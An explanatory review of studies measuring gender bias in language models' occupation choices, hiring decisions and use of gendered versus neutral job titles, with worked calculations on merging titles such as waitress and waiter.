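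The models usually gave an occupation the same majority gender as it has in the real workforce. In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, the majority was reversed, and 20 of these reversals were towards women. In US statistics, 23% of chefs are women, but in the four models' profiles the figure ranged from 59% to 100%. Gemini reversed the most occupations, including software developer (20% women in the workforce, 85% in its profiles) and engineer (15% and 78%).

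These reversals are real changes in ordering, since chef and engineer have moved past jobs that employ more women. But they are exceptions, as truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were still overwhelmingly male.

The study also separates the level from the regression slope, which measures how sharply a model's percentage of women rises from male-dominated jobs to female-dominated ones. A steep slope exaggerates the differences between jobs without reordering them. On DeepSeek's fitted curve, an occupation with 26% women in the workforce would have about 5% in the profiles, one with 36% would have about 45%, and one with 46% would have about 93%. Gemini's curve is much flatter, and the same three occupations would have about 17%, 28% and 44% women.

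For an occupation with the median share of women (36% across the 41 occupations), GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral gave a share 7 to 11 percentage points higher than the workforce's, while Gemini gave one 8 points lower. The regression that pools all four models gives a shortfall of 6.1 points, which is a poor summary of their behavior because three of the four overrepresented women.

### Why the direction changes with the task

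In other tasks, models produce too many men, and sometimes these are the same models. Feng and colleagues compared three tasks, using 12 models, 18 occupations and 89,253 outputs in English, French and Chinese. In one task, the model completed a sentence about an occupation by choosing from a list of gendered words. In the other two, it wrote a story or a news article, and the researchers identified the main character's gender.

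They calculated two scores for each occupation and averaged them:

Balance = P(woman) − P(man)

Stereotype = P(expected gender) − P(other gender)

The expected gender is female for eight of the occupations and male for ten. Balance measures the level, and the stereotype score measures how well the genders the model gives its characters match the expected ones. Both range from −1 to 1, and characters with no identifiable gender move both towards 0.

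In English, the models' stereotype scores were roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for sentence completion, 0.1 to 0.4 for stories, and about 0 for news articles, where balance rose above 0.6. Balance went the other way in French stories, falling below −0.4, which means men were the main characters far more often than women.

The English news articles are the clearest case of an ordering that nearly disappears. A model with a balance of exactly 0.6 and a stereotype score of 0 must have an average balance of about 0.68 in the eight female-associated occupations and 0.54 in the ten male-associated ones. Women outnumber men in both groups, and little of the difference between the groups remains. The stereotype score is not a pure measure of ordering, because it also depends on the overall balance when the two groups differ in size.

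Results also depend on whether a model is answering a question about a job or inventing a worker. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually performs 22 roles, of which 12 were occupations and 10 were domestic tasks. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.1, the same question, and also had them write material for films, videos and podcasts in which someone performs the role.

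When asked directly, the five general-purpose models came close to local opinion, with an average correlation of 0.81. Their answers implied that men perform the average role 44% of the time, while in the scripts men performed it 66% of the time. For cooks, the figure rose from 16% to 79%. The size of the gap is uncertain because converting survey answers to percentages required assumptions, such as counting "most often done by men" as 75% male. But six of the eight models shifted significantly towards men, and only UlizaLlama3, a model adapted for Swahili, shifted towards women.

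The size of the shift depended heavily on the language of the prompt. When English prompts described Indians, Kenyans or Nigerians, the shift was small and not statistically significant. It was four to six times larger in Hindi and Yoruba than in English, and about twice as large in Swahili. Hausa showed no effect. Grammatical gender is unlikely to fully explain these differences, because Hindi and Hausa have it and Yoruba and Swahili do not.

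These results seem to contradict the surplus of women in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the difference to the roles, stated nationality, language and how a character's gender was identified. Their prompts also asked for media scripts, and about three quarters of characters in film and television are men. Models trained on scripts may reproduce that proportion in the scripts they write. This is only an inference from the similar percentages, since the study did not trace the generated scripts back to training data.

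Recent models lean most strongly towards men when they are shown images. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four models that accept both images and text. The researchers generated 60 images for each of 15 occupations, showing workers with hidden or featureless faces, and discarded any with visible signs of gender. When asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender. The researchers then asked all four to guess whether the person was male or female. The table shows the percentage of "female" guesses for eight of the occupations.

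| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firefighter | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| pilot | 7.0% | 37% | 42% | 12% | 12% |
| chef | 26.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| scientist | 49.4% | 12% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| nurse | 87.3% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| hairdresser | 92.0% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| preschool teacher | 97.1% | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% |
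| makeup artist | 98.0% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

Qwen2-VL's percentages are far too male overall, but they mostly rank the occupations in the same order as the US workforce. Among the 15 occupations, 93 pairs received different percentages, and 74 of those pairs match the workforce order. Pilots and hairdressers are the clearest exceptions. Gendered job titles did not affect the answers because the question did not name the occupation, although the researchers labelled one set of images "waiter".

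A forced guess also makes a weak tendency look strong. If a model assigns "male" a slightly higher probability for every image and always gives the more probable answer, it will answer "male" every time. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of a model's confidence about any one image.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also examined the models' internal vectors. When the input included an image, the vectors for florists, hairdressers and several other occupations leaned female partway through the network, then lost much of that lean before the answer. When the researchers supplied the occupation's name without an image, the lean grew stronger instead. A version of Qwen2-VL that had not been through instruction training already showed a milder form of the loss with images.

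A simple way to describe all these results is to add two quantities:

log odds of a woman = default for the task + lean of the job

The default measures how often a model portrays women in a given kind of text or picture, and the lean measures how female or male it makes one job compared with others. Suppose the leans are 2 for nurse, 0 for doctor and −2 for mechanic. With a default of 1, women make up 95% of the model's nurses, 73% of its doctors and 27% of its mechanics. With a default of −3, the shares are 27%, 5% and 1%. Most nurses and doctors are women with the first default and men with the second, but the order of the three jobs is the same.

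The formula explains how the direction can change while the ordering stays the same, but not where each default comes from. Post-training is probably one reason English stories default to women, and patterns learned from film scripts may be one reason generated media default to men. For ambiguous images, Marin-Llobet and colleagues point to the common human assumption that an unspecified person is male. None of these studies isolates the causes well enough to measure how much each contributes.

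The prompt can also change these leans. When Kazemi and colleagues added an instruction to include balanced representation across genders, GPT-5.1's correlation with local opinion in the media task fell from 0.45 to −0.22. The instruction appears to have partly reversed which roles went to women, rather than simply raising their number everywhere. Asking for realistic demographics avoided this overcorrection but did not reliably improve the match with local opinion.

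### Associations and hiring decisions

A model that usually makes engineers men in its stories will not necessarily reject a woman who applies for an engineering job. When it writes a story, the model has to choose the worker's gender, so this measures which gender it associates with the job. A hiring decision measures how the model treats a particular candidate, whose name and qualifications are in the prompt.

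Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested hiring decisions with pairs of fictitious candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a man's name and the other a woman's. Thirteen models each judged 48,048 pairs, acting as a hiring manager and answering "yes" or "no" to advancing each candidate to a phone interview. Both candidates in a pair applied to the same posting, so the job title was worded the same for the man and the woman.

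GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced men 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the twelve newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points. The gap was largest for Claude 3 Haiku and below one point for seven of the ten. The other two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, showed no significant difference.

This hiring audit and the storytelling study *More Women, Same Stereotypes* both tested GPT-4o mini. In its stories, the percentage of men was on average 22 points lower than in the real workforce. In hiring, it favoured women by 1.85 points. Both results lean towards women, but the story figure would greatly overestimate the hiring gap.

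Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training moved newer models away from favouring men. They compare different models, only one of them from 2023, so they cannot isolate that cause. They also report a single gender gap for each model across all postings. A model that favoured women for secretarial jobs and men for technical ones could have a gap close to zero, so the audit would not detect the stereotype.

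## What changes when waitress and waiter are counted as one job?

Counted as one job, waitress and waiter are about 78% female in GPT-2's output, which is fairly close to the real workforce. Counted separately, waitress is almost entirely female and waiter almost entirely male. Merging the titles doesn't change how many women GPT-2 puts in the job, and it hardly changes the GPT-2 study's main finding that women end up in fewer jobs than men.

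### Two titles, one job

In GPT-2's completions of the two base prompts, Kirk and colleagues found that waitress made up 14% of women's jobs and waiter 4% of men's. Suppose for now that GPT-2 gave each title only to its own gender. Waitress is then 100% female and waiter 100% male. The study sent equal numbers of prompts about women and men, so the merged job's gender share is

0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.04) = 78% women.

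The published shares are rounded to whole percentages, so waitress could be anywhere from 13.5% to 14.5% and waiter from 3.5% to 4.5%. This puts the merged figure between 75% and 81%.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women made up 71.3% of US waiters and waitresses in 2019, the year the study used for comparison. The share was 69.8% in 2025, according to the bureau's *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* and its accompanying tables, averaged over 11 months because a government shutdown stopped data collection in October. Correcting for women's 47% share of the 2019 workforce lowers GPT-2's figure to 76%, or 73% to 79% allowing for rounding. GPT-2 therefore overstated women's share of the job by about 4 points, a small error compared with the typical 15 points across all jobs.

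GPT-2 described some men as waitresses, so the assumption that each title goes only to its own gender is not quite true. The lists of each gender's five most common jobs limit how much this can matter. Waitress is not on the men's list, so it accounts for at most 3.5% of men's jobs, and waiter likewise accounts for at most 5.5% of women's jobs. Within these limits, the merged job would be between 63% and 85% female. It is clearly mostly female in GPT-2's output, but whether it is more female than in the real workforce is less certain.

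Counting the two titles separately also hides differences between groups. The table shows the same calculation for prompts that added an ethnicity or religion, again assuming that each title is used only for its own gender.

| Prompt | Waitress, % of women's jobs | Waiter, % of men's jobs | Merged job, % women |
|---|---|---|---|
| no group stated | 14 | 4 | 78 |
| White | 17 | 6 | 74 |
| Black | 18 | 7 | 72 |
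| Hispanic | 16 | 7 | 70 |
| Asian | 14 | 9 | 61 |
| Muslim | 16 | 11 | 59 |
| Hindu | 12 | 9 | 57 |

As separate titles, waitress would be 100% female and waiter 100% male in every row. In the merged column, the job is much closer to balanced for Asian, Muslim and Hindu workers than for the other groups, mainly because GPT-2 gave the job of waiter to a larger share of the men. These differences are too large to be caused by rounding.

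### The distance between women's and men's jobs

One number can express how far apart the two genders' job lists are:

D = ½ × Σ |P(job | woman) − P(job | man)|

D is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no jobs in common. It equals the fraction of women who would have to change jobs for their list to match the men's. Labour economists use the same formula, the index of dissimilarity, to measure segregation in real workforces.

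As separate titles, waitress and waiter add ½ × (0.14 + 0.04) = 0.09 to D. As one job, they add ½ × (0.14 − 0.04) = 0.05. The difference of 0.04 equals the share of men who wait tables. Counting the titles separately treats these men as having a different job from the waitresses, although they do the same work.

Merging two titles cannot increase D, because |(a + c) − (b + d)| is never larger than |a − b| + |c − d|. It reduces D only if one title leans female and the other leans male, as gendered pairs do.

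Labour statistics already combine the two titles, so a fair comparison has to combine them in the model's output too. Based on employment totals from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 2.0% of employed women and 0.7% of employed men waited tables in 2019. The job therefore added about 0.006 to D for the US workforce. Counting waitresses and waiters separately would have raised that contribution to 0.013, even though the same people held the same jobs.

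### What merging leaves unchanged

If no woman is a waiter and no man is a waitress, merging the two titles only renames one entry on each list. The top five jobs still cover 41% of women's completions and 24% of men's. Covering half of the completions still takes 8 jobs for women and 16 for men.

The Gini coefficients also stay the same if each gender's list contains only the jobs assigned to that gender. If both lists include every title, with a zero for each job never assigned to that gender, merging the two titles removes one zero from each list. Removing a zero keeps n × (1 − G) constant, where n is the number of jobs on the list and G is the Gini coefficient. With 250 titles, GPT-2's coefficient for women would fall from 0.951 to 0.9508.

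Kirk and colleagues attribute the strong link between "waitress" and women partly to the word being gendered. That is a good reason for few waitresses in the model's output to be men (the gender share), but it does not explain why one woman in seven is a waitress (the job share).

Gendered job titles could still affect the results indirectly, even after the counts for "waitress" and "waiter" are merged. GPT-2 predicts words rather than jobs, so "woman" in the prompt may raise the probability of any female word, which would favour "waitress" over neutral titles.

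The figures for men give a rough idea of how much the word "woman" may favour "waitress". Men were waiters about 5.7 times as often in GPT-2's output as in the US workforce, and women were waitresses about 7.1 times as often. If the ratio for women had also been 5.7, about 11% of women in the output would have been waitresses instead of 14%. Most of the excess looks like a general overuse of restaurant work. But "man" may favour "waiter" in the same way, so wording could have a larger effect on both than this comparison suggests.

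### Salesman and salesperson

Merging salesman and salesperson has a different effect, because men can receive both titles. Both are among GPT-2's 50 most frequent titles, but the paper doesn't give their job shares, so the following figures are invented.

Suppose that of 100 men, 8 are security guards, 6 salesmen, 5 managers, 4 janitors, 4 waiters, 3 salespersons and 3 mechanics, and the rest have rarer jobs. Of 100 women, 4 are salespersons and none are salesmen.

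| Statistic | Counted separately | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Men's top-five share | 27% | 30% |
| Job share in sales, men | salesman 6%, salesperson 3% | 9% |
| Job share in sales, women | salesperson 4% | 4% |
| Gender share, women | salesman 0%, salesperson 57% | 31% |
| Amount added to D | 0.035 | 0.025 |

Counting waitress and waiter as two jobs makes the men's jobs look more varied than they are, because one job takes up two places on their list. The women's list is the same either way, so counting them separately could exaggerate the finding that GPT-2 gives men a wider range of jobs.

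It also makes "salesperson" look like a mostly female job, because two thirds of the men in sales have the other title. Women held 48.8% of US sales jobs in 2019. Compared with that figure, the model seems to put too many women in sales if the researcher looks only at "salesperson", and too few if the titles are merged.

However, merging the two titles has little effect on the GPT-2 study's main result. If k jobs cover half of the men after one pair is merged, then k + 1 of the original titles are enough to cover them. Merging one pair therefore lowers the number of jobs needed by at most one, from 16 to 15. Lowering it to the women's 8 would take at least eight such mergers, and the women's number would have to stay the same. Kirk and colleagues class only three of GPT-2's 50 most frequent titles as gendered.

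The study contains one clear case of men receiving both titles. When the prompt described a gay man, 7% of the jobs were waiter and 4% were waitress, and both titles made the top five. Counted as one job, they make up 11% and are the most common job by a wide margin. The top five's combined share is 27% with separate titles. Merging them would make it between 27% and 31%, depending on the share of the job that moves into the top five.

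Researchers can merge only the titles that their software finds. The program that extracted GPT-2's job titles missed "maintenance man", so the study lost those sentences. If the program often missed titles ending in "man", the men's list would look less varied than it was. Counting salesman and salesperson as separate jobs has the opposite effect. The program also mislabelled the first name Princess as a job title, so the researchers removed 2,000 sentences.

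### Comparing gendered titles with official counts

The official statistics have one category for waiters and waitresses, but GPT-2 outputs them as two titles. Kirk and colleagues matched waitress to the number of women in the category and waiter to the number of men. They matched salesman to the number of men in sales and related occupations, and salesperson to the number of all workers in them, so the men in sales are counted in both baselines.

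This works well for job share. The percentage of employed women who wait tables is the right baseline for the percentage of GPT-2's women who are waitresses. For Hispanic women, these figures are 3% and 16% in the paper's table. (The main text gives 18% for GPT-2, which is the table's figure for Black women.)

The matching is circular for gender share. If every woman in the category is counted as a waitress and every man as a waiter, the baseline for waitress is 100% female by assumption. A model will match that baseline by using the word correctly, even if it gives restaurant serving jobs to women far too often.

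Gendered titles such as salesman, waiter and waitress could make GPT-2's agreement with the workforce look better than it is. The study averaged titles that share an official category, which left 35 entries, including these three. At least one of the three appears in 99 of the 595 possible pairs. If all 35 entries went into the ranking, and GPT-2 and the workforce data put all 99 pairs in the same order, Kendall's tau for the other 32 entries would be about 0.55 instead of 0.628, ignoring ties. The true effect is probably smaller, because GPT-2's waitresses were less uniformly female than its nurses or maids.

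The matching may also have added to the apparent pull towards an even gender split. The baseline for waitress is 100% women, which no model can exceed, so any man described as a waitress counts as a move towards parity. So does any woman described as a waiter or salesman, where the baseline is 0%. The study measured the pull only in jobs with more than 75% or less than 25% women. If it had merged waitress and waiter, their baseline would have been 71.3%, and the combined job would have fallen outside both groups.

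Kirk and colleagues observe that more of the common jobs are dominated by men than by women. Merging waitress and waiter would narrow that gap by one job, because it would remove waiter from the male side without removing a job from the female side. It would also help their regressions, some of which failed to converge because a job varied too little between groups. If no man is a waitress, the regression has no finite estimate for the effect of "woman". For the merged job, the estimate is finite, with the odds about 3.9 times as high for women as for men.

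### Should gendered forms count as one job?

The main reason to count waitress and waiter as one job is that the difference between the words is grammatical and doesn't reflect a stereotype about work. Suppose a model makes 10% of women waitresses and 10% of men waiters. It gives both genders the same job equally often, but counting the titles separately would produce two completely segregated jobs and add 0.10 to D. If the same model wrote "server" for everyone, the job would be 50% female and add nothing to D. A measure of job stereotypes should give the same result in both cases.

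Counting the two titles separately can hide a successful correction. Lu and colleagues tried to reduce bias by adding a copy of each training sentence with the gendered words swapped, so that "waitress" became "waiter" and "she" became "he". If every sentence about a waitress has a matching sentence about a waiter, the merged job is exactly balanced in the training text. Counted separately, though, waitress is still 100% female and waiter 100% male.

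There are also good reasons to count the two titles separately, because the choice between them can itself be evidence. GPT-2 gave gay men the woman's title "waitress", apparently because of their sexuality, and merging the titles would hide this. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks for job suggestions for a Colombian friend whose pronoun is "xe" and the model replies "Waitress". Their 22 broad job categories would count a waitress and a waiter the same.

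Gendered forms can also affect how software treats a job seeker. In *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025) tested systems that rank job titles by how well they match a given title, using occupations in masculine and feminine forms in four languages. They propose comparing rankings with rank-biased overlap, which measures the similarity of two ranked lists and gives the most weight to the top places. All the multilingual models they tested showed some gender bias. This test would have been impossible if the masculine and feminine forms had been merged beforehand.

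A researcher can keep both kinds of evidence by splitting the probability of a title into two parts:

P(title | gender) = P(job | gender) × P(title | job, gender)

The share of a group called waitresses is the share who wait tables multiplied by the fraction of those who are called waitresses rather than waiters. In GPT-2's output, 4% of gay men were waitresses, since 11% waited tables and 36% of those were called waitresses. A stereotype about restaurant work would show up in the 11%, and a stereotype about gay men's femininity in the 36%. Merging the two titles loses information only if the researcher discards the second figure. Merging is the better default for measuring job stereotypes, with the choice of word reported separately.

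Deciding which titles belong together is harder. The word pairs Lu and colleagues swapped include waiter and waitress, but also manager and manageress, tutors and governesses, and governor and matron. In ordinary use, the last two pairs don't name the same job, and most speakers treat "manager" as neutral. "Maid" is also a problem, since it usually means a woman but has no common male counterpart. Kirk and colleagues did not class it as gendered, and XLNet, the other model they tested, gave "maid" as the job for 5% of men.

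Merging job titles too broadly can hide differences between jobs. The official category for food preparation and serving was 54.5% female in 2019, but it combined chefs and head cooks, who were 22.0% female, with hosts and hostesses, who were 82.1% female. Sorting titles automatically can also introduce errors. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to sort titles into their 22 categories, and people who checked 250 titles agreed with its choice 87.6% of the time.

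### Avoiding gendered titles

Some researchers try to avoid the problem by testing only neutral titles. Lu and colleagues chose words such as "salesperson", "businessperson" and "police officer", and measured how much more likely each was after "he" than after "she". Their list also includes "fisherman", which is a gendered title, so part of any difference between "he" and "she" for that word comes from its spelling.

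Their results on neutral titles are easier to interpret. In a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, the log probability of a job title differed by an average of 0.054 between male and female openings, which is a difference of about 5.5% in probability. Swapping all gendered words in the copied sentences reduced the average difference to 0.008. Because nearly all the tested titles were neutral, this reduction reflects weaker associations between gender and jobs rather than a change in which gendered form the model used.

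Garg and colleagues likewise treated occupations as neutral words when they compared distances in word embeddings with women's share of each job. They excluded words with several meanings, such as "conductor", from the regressions. On average, jobs with an even gender split did not lean toward either gender in the embeddings. A gendered form would probably not fit this pattern, because "waitress" would lie close to female words even if half of all table staff were men. Embeddings have no counts to add, so merging "waitress" and "waiter" would require something like averaging their vectors.

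Neutral titles are the cleaner choice when the researcher names the job, as in most of the studies of recent models, but they limit which jobs a study can cover. The occupation list that Lu and colleagues used has no title for waiting tables, the most common job for women in GPT-2's output.

When the model chooses the job, the researcher can't prevent gendered titles from appearing, but can drop them before counting. Merging them is much better, because dropping a title also removes the workers who hold it. Dropping waitress, waiter and salesman from the GPT-2 results would reduce women's top-five share from 41% to between 31% and 37%, and leave men's at about 21% to 25%. Women would still be more concentrated in a few jobs than men, but the results would omit the 14% of women who waited tables.

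## When do models write congresswoman, congressman or congressperson?

English has up to three titles for some jobs: a feminine form such as "congresswoman", a masculine form such as "congressman" and a neutral form such as "congressperson". A model's choice among them depends partly on what it associates with the worker and partly on habits of wording. In a plain sentence about a named person, models from 2024 and earlier mostly favour a gendered form, but a single line about language can make the neutral form the most likely. When chat models edit someone else's text, they usually replace gendered titles with neutral wording.

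Models learn these titles from their training text. In *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) counted 4,551 uses of "congressman" and 419 of "congresswoman" in 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that developers often use for training. They also counted 44,004 uses of "spokesman" and 14,044 of "spokeswoman". These counts reflect both how many men hold such jobs and how often writers use the masculine title for anyone, so a model's use of "congressman" may reflect an assumption that the person is a man or just how common the word is.

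### The probability of the neutral form

Watson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do language models practice what they preach?*, measured the choice of form separately from the choice of job. They compiled 52 sets of three titles, such as server, waitress and waiter, and put each title into a sentence like "Emma is a waitress". They used 20 unisex, 10 female and 10 male names. They tested three older OpenAI models, three sizes of Google's Flan-T5, and Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1.

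For each sentence, they calculated the neutral form's share of the probability of all three titles:

P(neutral form) ÷ [P(neutral form) + P(feminine form) + P(masculine form)]

Suppose that after "Emma is a", a model gives "congresswoman" a probability of 0.006 and "congressman" and "congressperson" 0.002 each. The neutral share is 0.002 ÷ 0.010 = 20%. If all three probabilities were ten times higher, the share would still be 20%, because it measures only which title the model uses, not how likely the model is to describe Emma as a member of Congress.

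Each of the 52 sets allows only one neutral form, so "firefighter" or "server" counts but any other neutral wording for the same job does not. The sets also include words that few people use and some that aren't jobs, such as "caveperson" and "wingperson", which probably lowers the average neutral share.

### Asking for "correct" language

In the first experiment, Watson and colleagues asked models for the best word to complete each sentence. Some prompts began with a line such as "Assume you want to use language that is correct", with seven qualities tried in all, including "natural", "grammatical" and "standard". Others began with a political label ("Assume you want to sound conservative") or a political stance, such as wanting inclusive language or wanting to avoid "overly PC language". For each sentence, they checked whether the neutral words' share under the seven qualities was closer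 to their share under the progressive prompts or the conservative ones.

When prompts included stances, models asked for "correct" or "natural" language wrote closer to the conservative side in almost all cases. When prompts included only labels, the results for job and role titles were mixed. For pronouns, requests for correct language gave results closer to the conservative label, probably because singular "they" is less widely accepted than titles like "firefighter".

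Invented numbers can show how labels and stances give different results. Suppose a model's neutral share is 40% when it is asked for correct language, 30% when asked to sound conservative and 45% when asked to sound progressive. "Correct" is then closer to the progressive label. Now suppose the conservative stance also gives 30%, but the progressive stance, which asks for inclusive language, gives 75%. "Correct" is now closer to the conservative stance, although its neutral share is still 40%. Watson and colleagues attribute the conservative result largely to progressive stances raising the neutral share more than progressive labels did.

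The result also matters more for some models than others. The gap in neutral share between progressive and conservative stances was 48 percentage points for OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and 43 for text-davinci-003, but 11 to 14 points for the Llama models. It was only 1 point for two of the Flan-T5 models, so it matters little which stance they are closer to.

### Drawing attention to the wording

The second experiment tested whether models use neutral forms more often when the prompt draws attention to the choice of words. The researchers compared a plain sentence with questions about the best or most likely word. They also added opening lines in which they listed the three titles, asked for gender-inclusive language, or mentioned that the person uses gender-neutral language.

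They fitted a beta regression, which is a regression for outcomes that are fractions. Its coefficients can be turned into estimated neutral shares, assuming the usual logit scale:

neutral share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is the model's baseline plus the coefficient for each feature of the prompt. For text-davinci-003, the baseline is −0.85, which gives a share of 30%. Asking for inclusive language adds 2.25, which raises z to 1.40 and the share to 80%. The table shows these estimates for the 12 sets of titles that the researchers tested on all nine models.

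| Model | Plain sentence | After a list of the three titles | After a request for inclusive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-curie-001 | 31% | 34% | 47% |
| text-davinci-002 | 26% | 58% | 77% |
| text-davinci-003 | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Flan-T5 small | 13% | 48% | 13% |
| Flan-T5 large | 23% | 40% | 23% |
| Flan-T5 XL | 41% | 39% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31% | 49% | 52% |
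| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 50% | 53% |

Listing the titles in the prompt raised the share of neutral titles in eight of the nine models, even though the researchers stated no preference and averaged over every order of the titles. The list may act as a hint that wording matters. But language models also tend to repeat words from their prompts, which could increase the use of a rare word like "congressperson" the most.

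Turning the sentence into a question about wording had a less consistent effect. By the same calculation, the most direct question, which asked for the best word to refer to the person, raised text-davinci-003's neutral share from 30% to 45%, but lowered Llama 3.1's from 35% to 30% and text-curie-001's from 31% to 19%. There is therefore good evidence that models use more neutral forms when the opening lines highlight wording, but questions about wording do not always have this effect.

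### The same jobs under different titles

A change in the neutral share can look like a change in stereotypes. Suppose a model completes "Emma works as a" 100 times under a plain prompt and 100 times under a prompt that requests inclusive language. The neutral shares in this example, 30% and 80%, are those of text-davinci-003, but the jobs are invented for illustration.

| Title | Plain prompt | Inclusive prompt |
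|---|---|---|
| waitress | 14 | 4 |
| server | 6 | 16 |
| saleswoman | 7 | 2 |
| salesperson | 3 | 8 |
| nurse | 12 | 12 |
| All gendered titles | 21 | 6 |

The number of gendered titles falls by more than two thirds under the inclusive prompt, but the model still has Emma waiting tables 20 times and working in sales 10 times, as it did before. If David waits tables 10 times under each prompt, women make up two thirds of the model's table staff both times. A researcher who counted "waitress" as a separate job would wrongly report that the inclusive prompt had moved women out of restaurant work.

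Real prompts may change both the wording and the jobs, so researchers have to measure both. *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose pronouns with and without a little irrelevant context. The context shifted the choices considerably and weakened or removed their correlation with cultural stereotypes. The gender of a pronoun for an unrelated person became the best predictor of the model's choice. An instruction about inclusive titles is much less neutral than this irrelevant context, so it could easily affect more than the titles.

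### Chat models as editors

Nobody appears to have published a retest of the nine models. OpenAI has withdrawn access to the token probabilities that the method requires, so nobody can now repeat the experiment on its three models. The closest follow-up tests different models on a different task.

In *Analyzing values about gendered language reform in LLMs' revisions*, Watson, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and three smaller chat models to revise 527 sentences from personal web pages. Each sentence appeared with a neutral, a feminine and a masculine title from one of 50 sets. The prompt also gave the writer's gender or pronouns. Each model received 14,229 prompts.

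All four models replaced gendered titles more often than neutral ones, usually with neutral wording. When a model used something other than the three listed titles, such as "paramedic" for "ambulancewoman", the new wording was gender-neutral in about 96% of a hand-checked sample. Counting only the listed titles would miss these replacements.

Whether the models replaced a gendered title depended heavily on the writer's gender. For GPT-4o, the regression implies that the odds of replacement were 23 to 27 times as high when the prompt described a nonbinary person or used "they" as when the writer's gender matched the title. The models used neutral titles almost always for nonbinary people and sometimes for women and men.

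The way the prompt conveyed gender also affected how often the models revised job titles. In one example, a model left "fireman" unchanged when the prompt mentioned a friend writing "his" page, but changed it to "firefighter" when the friend "uses he/him pronouns". Stating the pronouns made the odds of a revision about 11 times as high for GPT-4o and 2.6 times as high for each of the other three models. Some of these extra revisions introduced gendered titles, so stating the pronouns did not always make the wording more neutral.

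The choice of form also depended on stereotypes about the work. The models were more likely to replace a feminine title when the rest of the sentence sounded stereotypically male, but they weren't more likely to replace a masculine title in a stereotypically female sentence. A low count of "forewoman" could therefore reflect a preference for neutral titles, a reluctance to describe women in that job, or both.

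The models gave inconsistent explanations for their revisions. They described the change as more inclusive, or the original as less so, in 29% of cases when they removed a gendered title and 6% when they removed a neutral one. They cited natural-sounding language in 4% and 8% of cases, respectively. These explanations fit the earlier experiment, in which requests for "natural" language did not raise the share of neutral titles as much as requests for inclusive language.

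Both studies test Llama 3.1 8B, the first without instruction training and the second with it. Their tasks are too different for a comparison to isolate the effect of that training.

### Neutral titles with gendered pronouns

A neutral title does not keep the rest of a text neutral. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) presents 640 short English texts by 100 writers. Each text is about a person identified by a name, an occupation, a form of address such as "Mrs", or a family term such as "husband", and either refers to the person as "he", "she" or "they" or uses no pronoun. In April 2025, the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite every text as journalism and as humour. They counted an error when a rewrite changed the person's gender or added one that the original had not given.

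The models made errors in fewer than 5% of texts that already used "he" or "she". Errors were common when the original used "they" or no pronoun, and the genders the models added followed stereotypes, such as "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. For nouns without a strong association, such as "healthcare worker", the models added "he" more often than "she". In one rewrite, Gemini described a social worker of unstated gender as a "nice lady".

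Models made fewer errors with occupations than with the other kinds of noun, perhaps because developers have worked harder on occupations. But ProText accepts any rewrite that removes gender, so it cannot measure how often a model replaces "congresswoman" with "congressperson". It does show that counting job titles misses some stereotyping, because a model can keep the title neutral and still choose a pronoun that fits the stereotype.

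The evidence for later models is less direct. The University of Washington (2026) describes a study of 23,800 children's stories about animals, written by six models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The animal was male in 41% of responses, female in 2%, and had neutral pronouns or no gender in 57%. The study's senior author suggests that companies use neutrality to avoid bias and have nearly erased female characters as a result. The pattern may not hold for workers, since several models write too many women in stories about jobs, but it is a reason to check which gendered words the neutral ones replace.

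### Training on neutral titles

Developers can also change a model's habits with further training. Bartl and Leavy compiled 692 pairs of gendered and neutral words, added an existing list that includes waitress and server, and used them to rewrite a small set of texts (about 514,000 tokens). In a second version, they also changed "he" and "she" to "they". They then trained GPT-2, RoBERTa and Microsoft's PHI-1.5 on each version for one or three passes, producing 12 retrained models.

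They report an overall reduction in stereotyping, but their two stereotype tests gave different results. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical of two sentences, and 50% indicates no preference. All 12 retrained models moved closer to 50%. RoBERTa improved the most, from 60.15% to 49.04%, while GPT-2's best result was a fall from 56.87% to 54.2%. The test has 262 pairs, so GPT-2's improvement is 7 pairs. RedditBias compares how well models predict stereotypical Reddit sentences about women and men. On that test, only 2 of the 12 improved on the original model. Neither test measures which jobs a model gives to women or which titles it uses.

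In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) later tested which words the retrained GPT-2 models predicted when referring back to a person. Replacing words such as "chairman" with "chairperson" in the training text appeared to make singular "they" more acceptable to the models, but masculine references were still the most probable after a neutral noun.

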